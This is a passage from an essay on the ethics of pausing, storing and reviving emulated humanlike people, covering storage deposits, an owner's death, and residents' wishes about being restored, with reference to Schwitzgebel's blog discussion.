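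People who have their bodies preserved after death in the hope of revival depend on others in a similar way, but they also need technology that does not exist. McKenzie and colleagues note that researchers have preserved and revived small organisms such as nematode worms, but have never preserved a mammal by a method shown to be reversible. The owner of a paused perfumer can resume her at any time, so if she stays in storage for a century, it is because nobody was willing to pay for her.

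The owner should be the first to pay for storing an emulated person, since the owner started her. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* asks whether the public should subsidise storage for people who cannot afford it. There is a good case for this if an owner goes bankrupt, since we don't abandon children when their parents lose their money. But if the public always paid, owners could start as many people as they liked and leave the bill to everyone else. Requiring a deposit before anyone starts a scan would prevent this, and the deposit would have to cover waking people up as well as storing them.

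The same deposit would protect the residents if the owner died. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, a reader imagines giving a digital puppy to a five-year-old girl who dies eighty years later, when the dog is as lively as ever, and asks what anyone owes it. A dog could go to a new family that would decide everything for it. The storyteller is an adult, so an heir who inherits the machine should not inherit him too. Somebody independent would have to resume him, tell him that the owner had died, and ask where he wanted to live. An owner who got bored with him could stop seeing him, but should give him the same choice of where to live instead of shutting him down.

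Some residents might refuse to be stored at all. Another of Schwitzgebel's readers mentions orders not to restore someone, which a person might sign for religious reasons. A resident might also fear that a thief or a cruel heir will one day get the file and start it. Schwitzgebel argues that a villain who secretly deleted Shriya's backup would wrong her by putting her at risk, even if she never needed it. But keeping a backup can also put someone at risk, and the person stored in it is best placed to weigh these dangers. Before pausing a resident, the owner should therefore ask how long they are willing to wait, who may wake them, and whether they would rather not wake at all.
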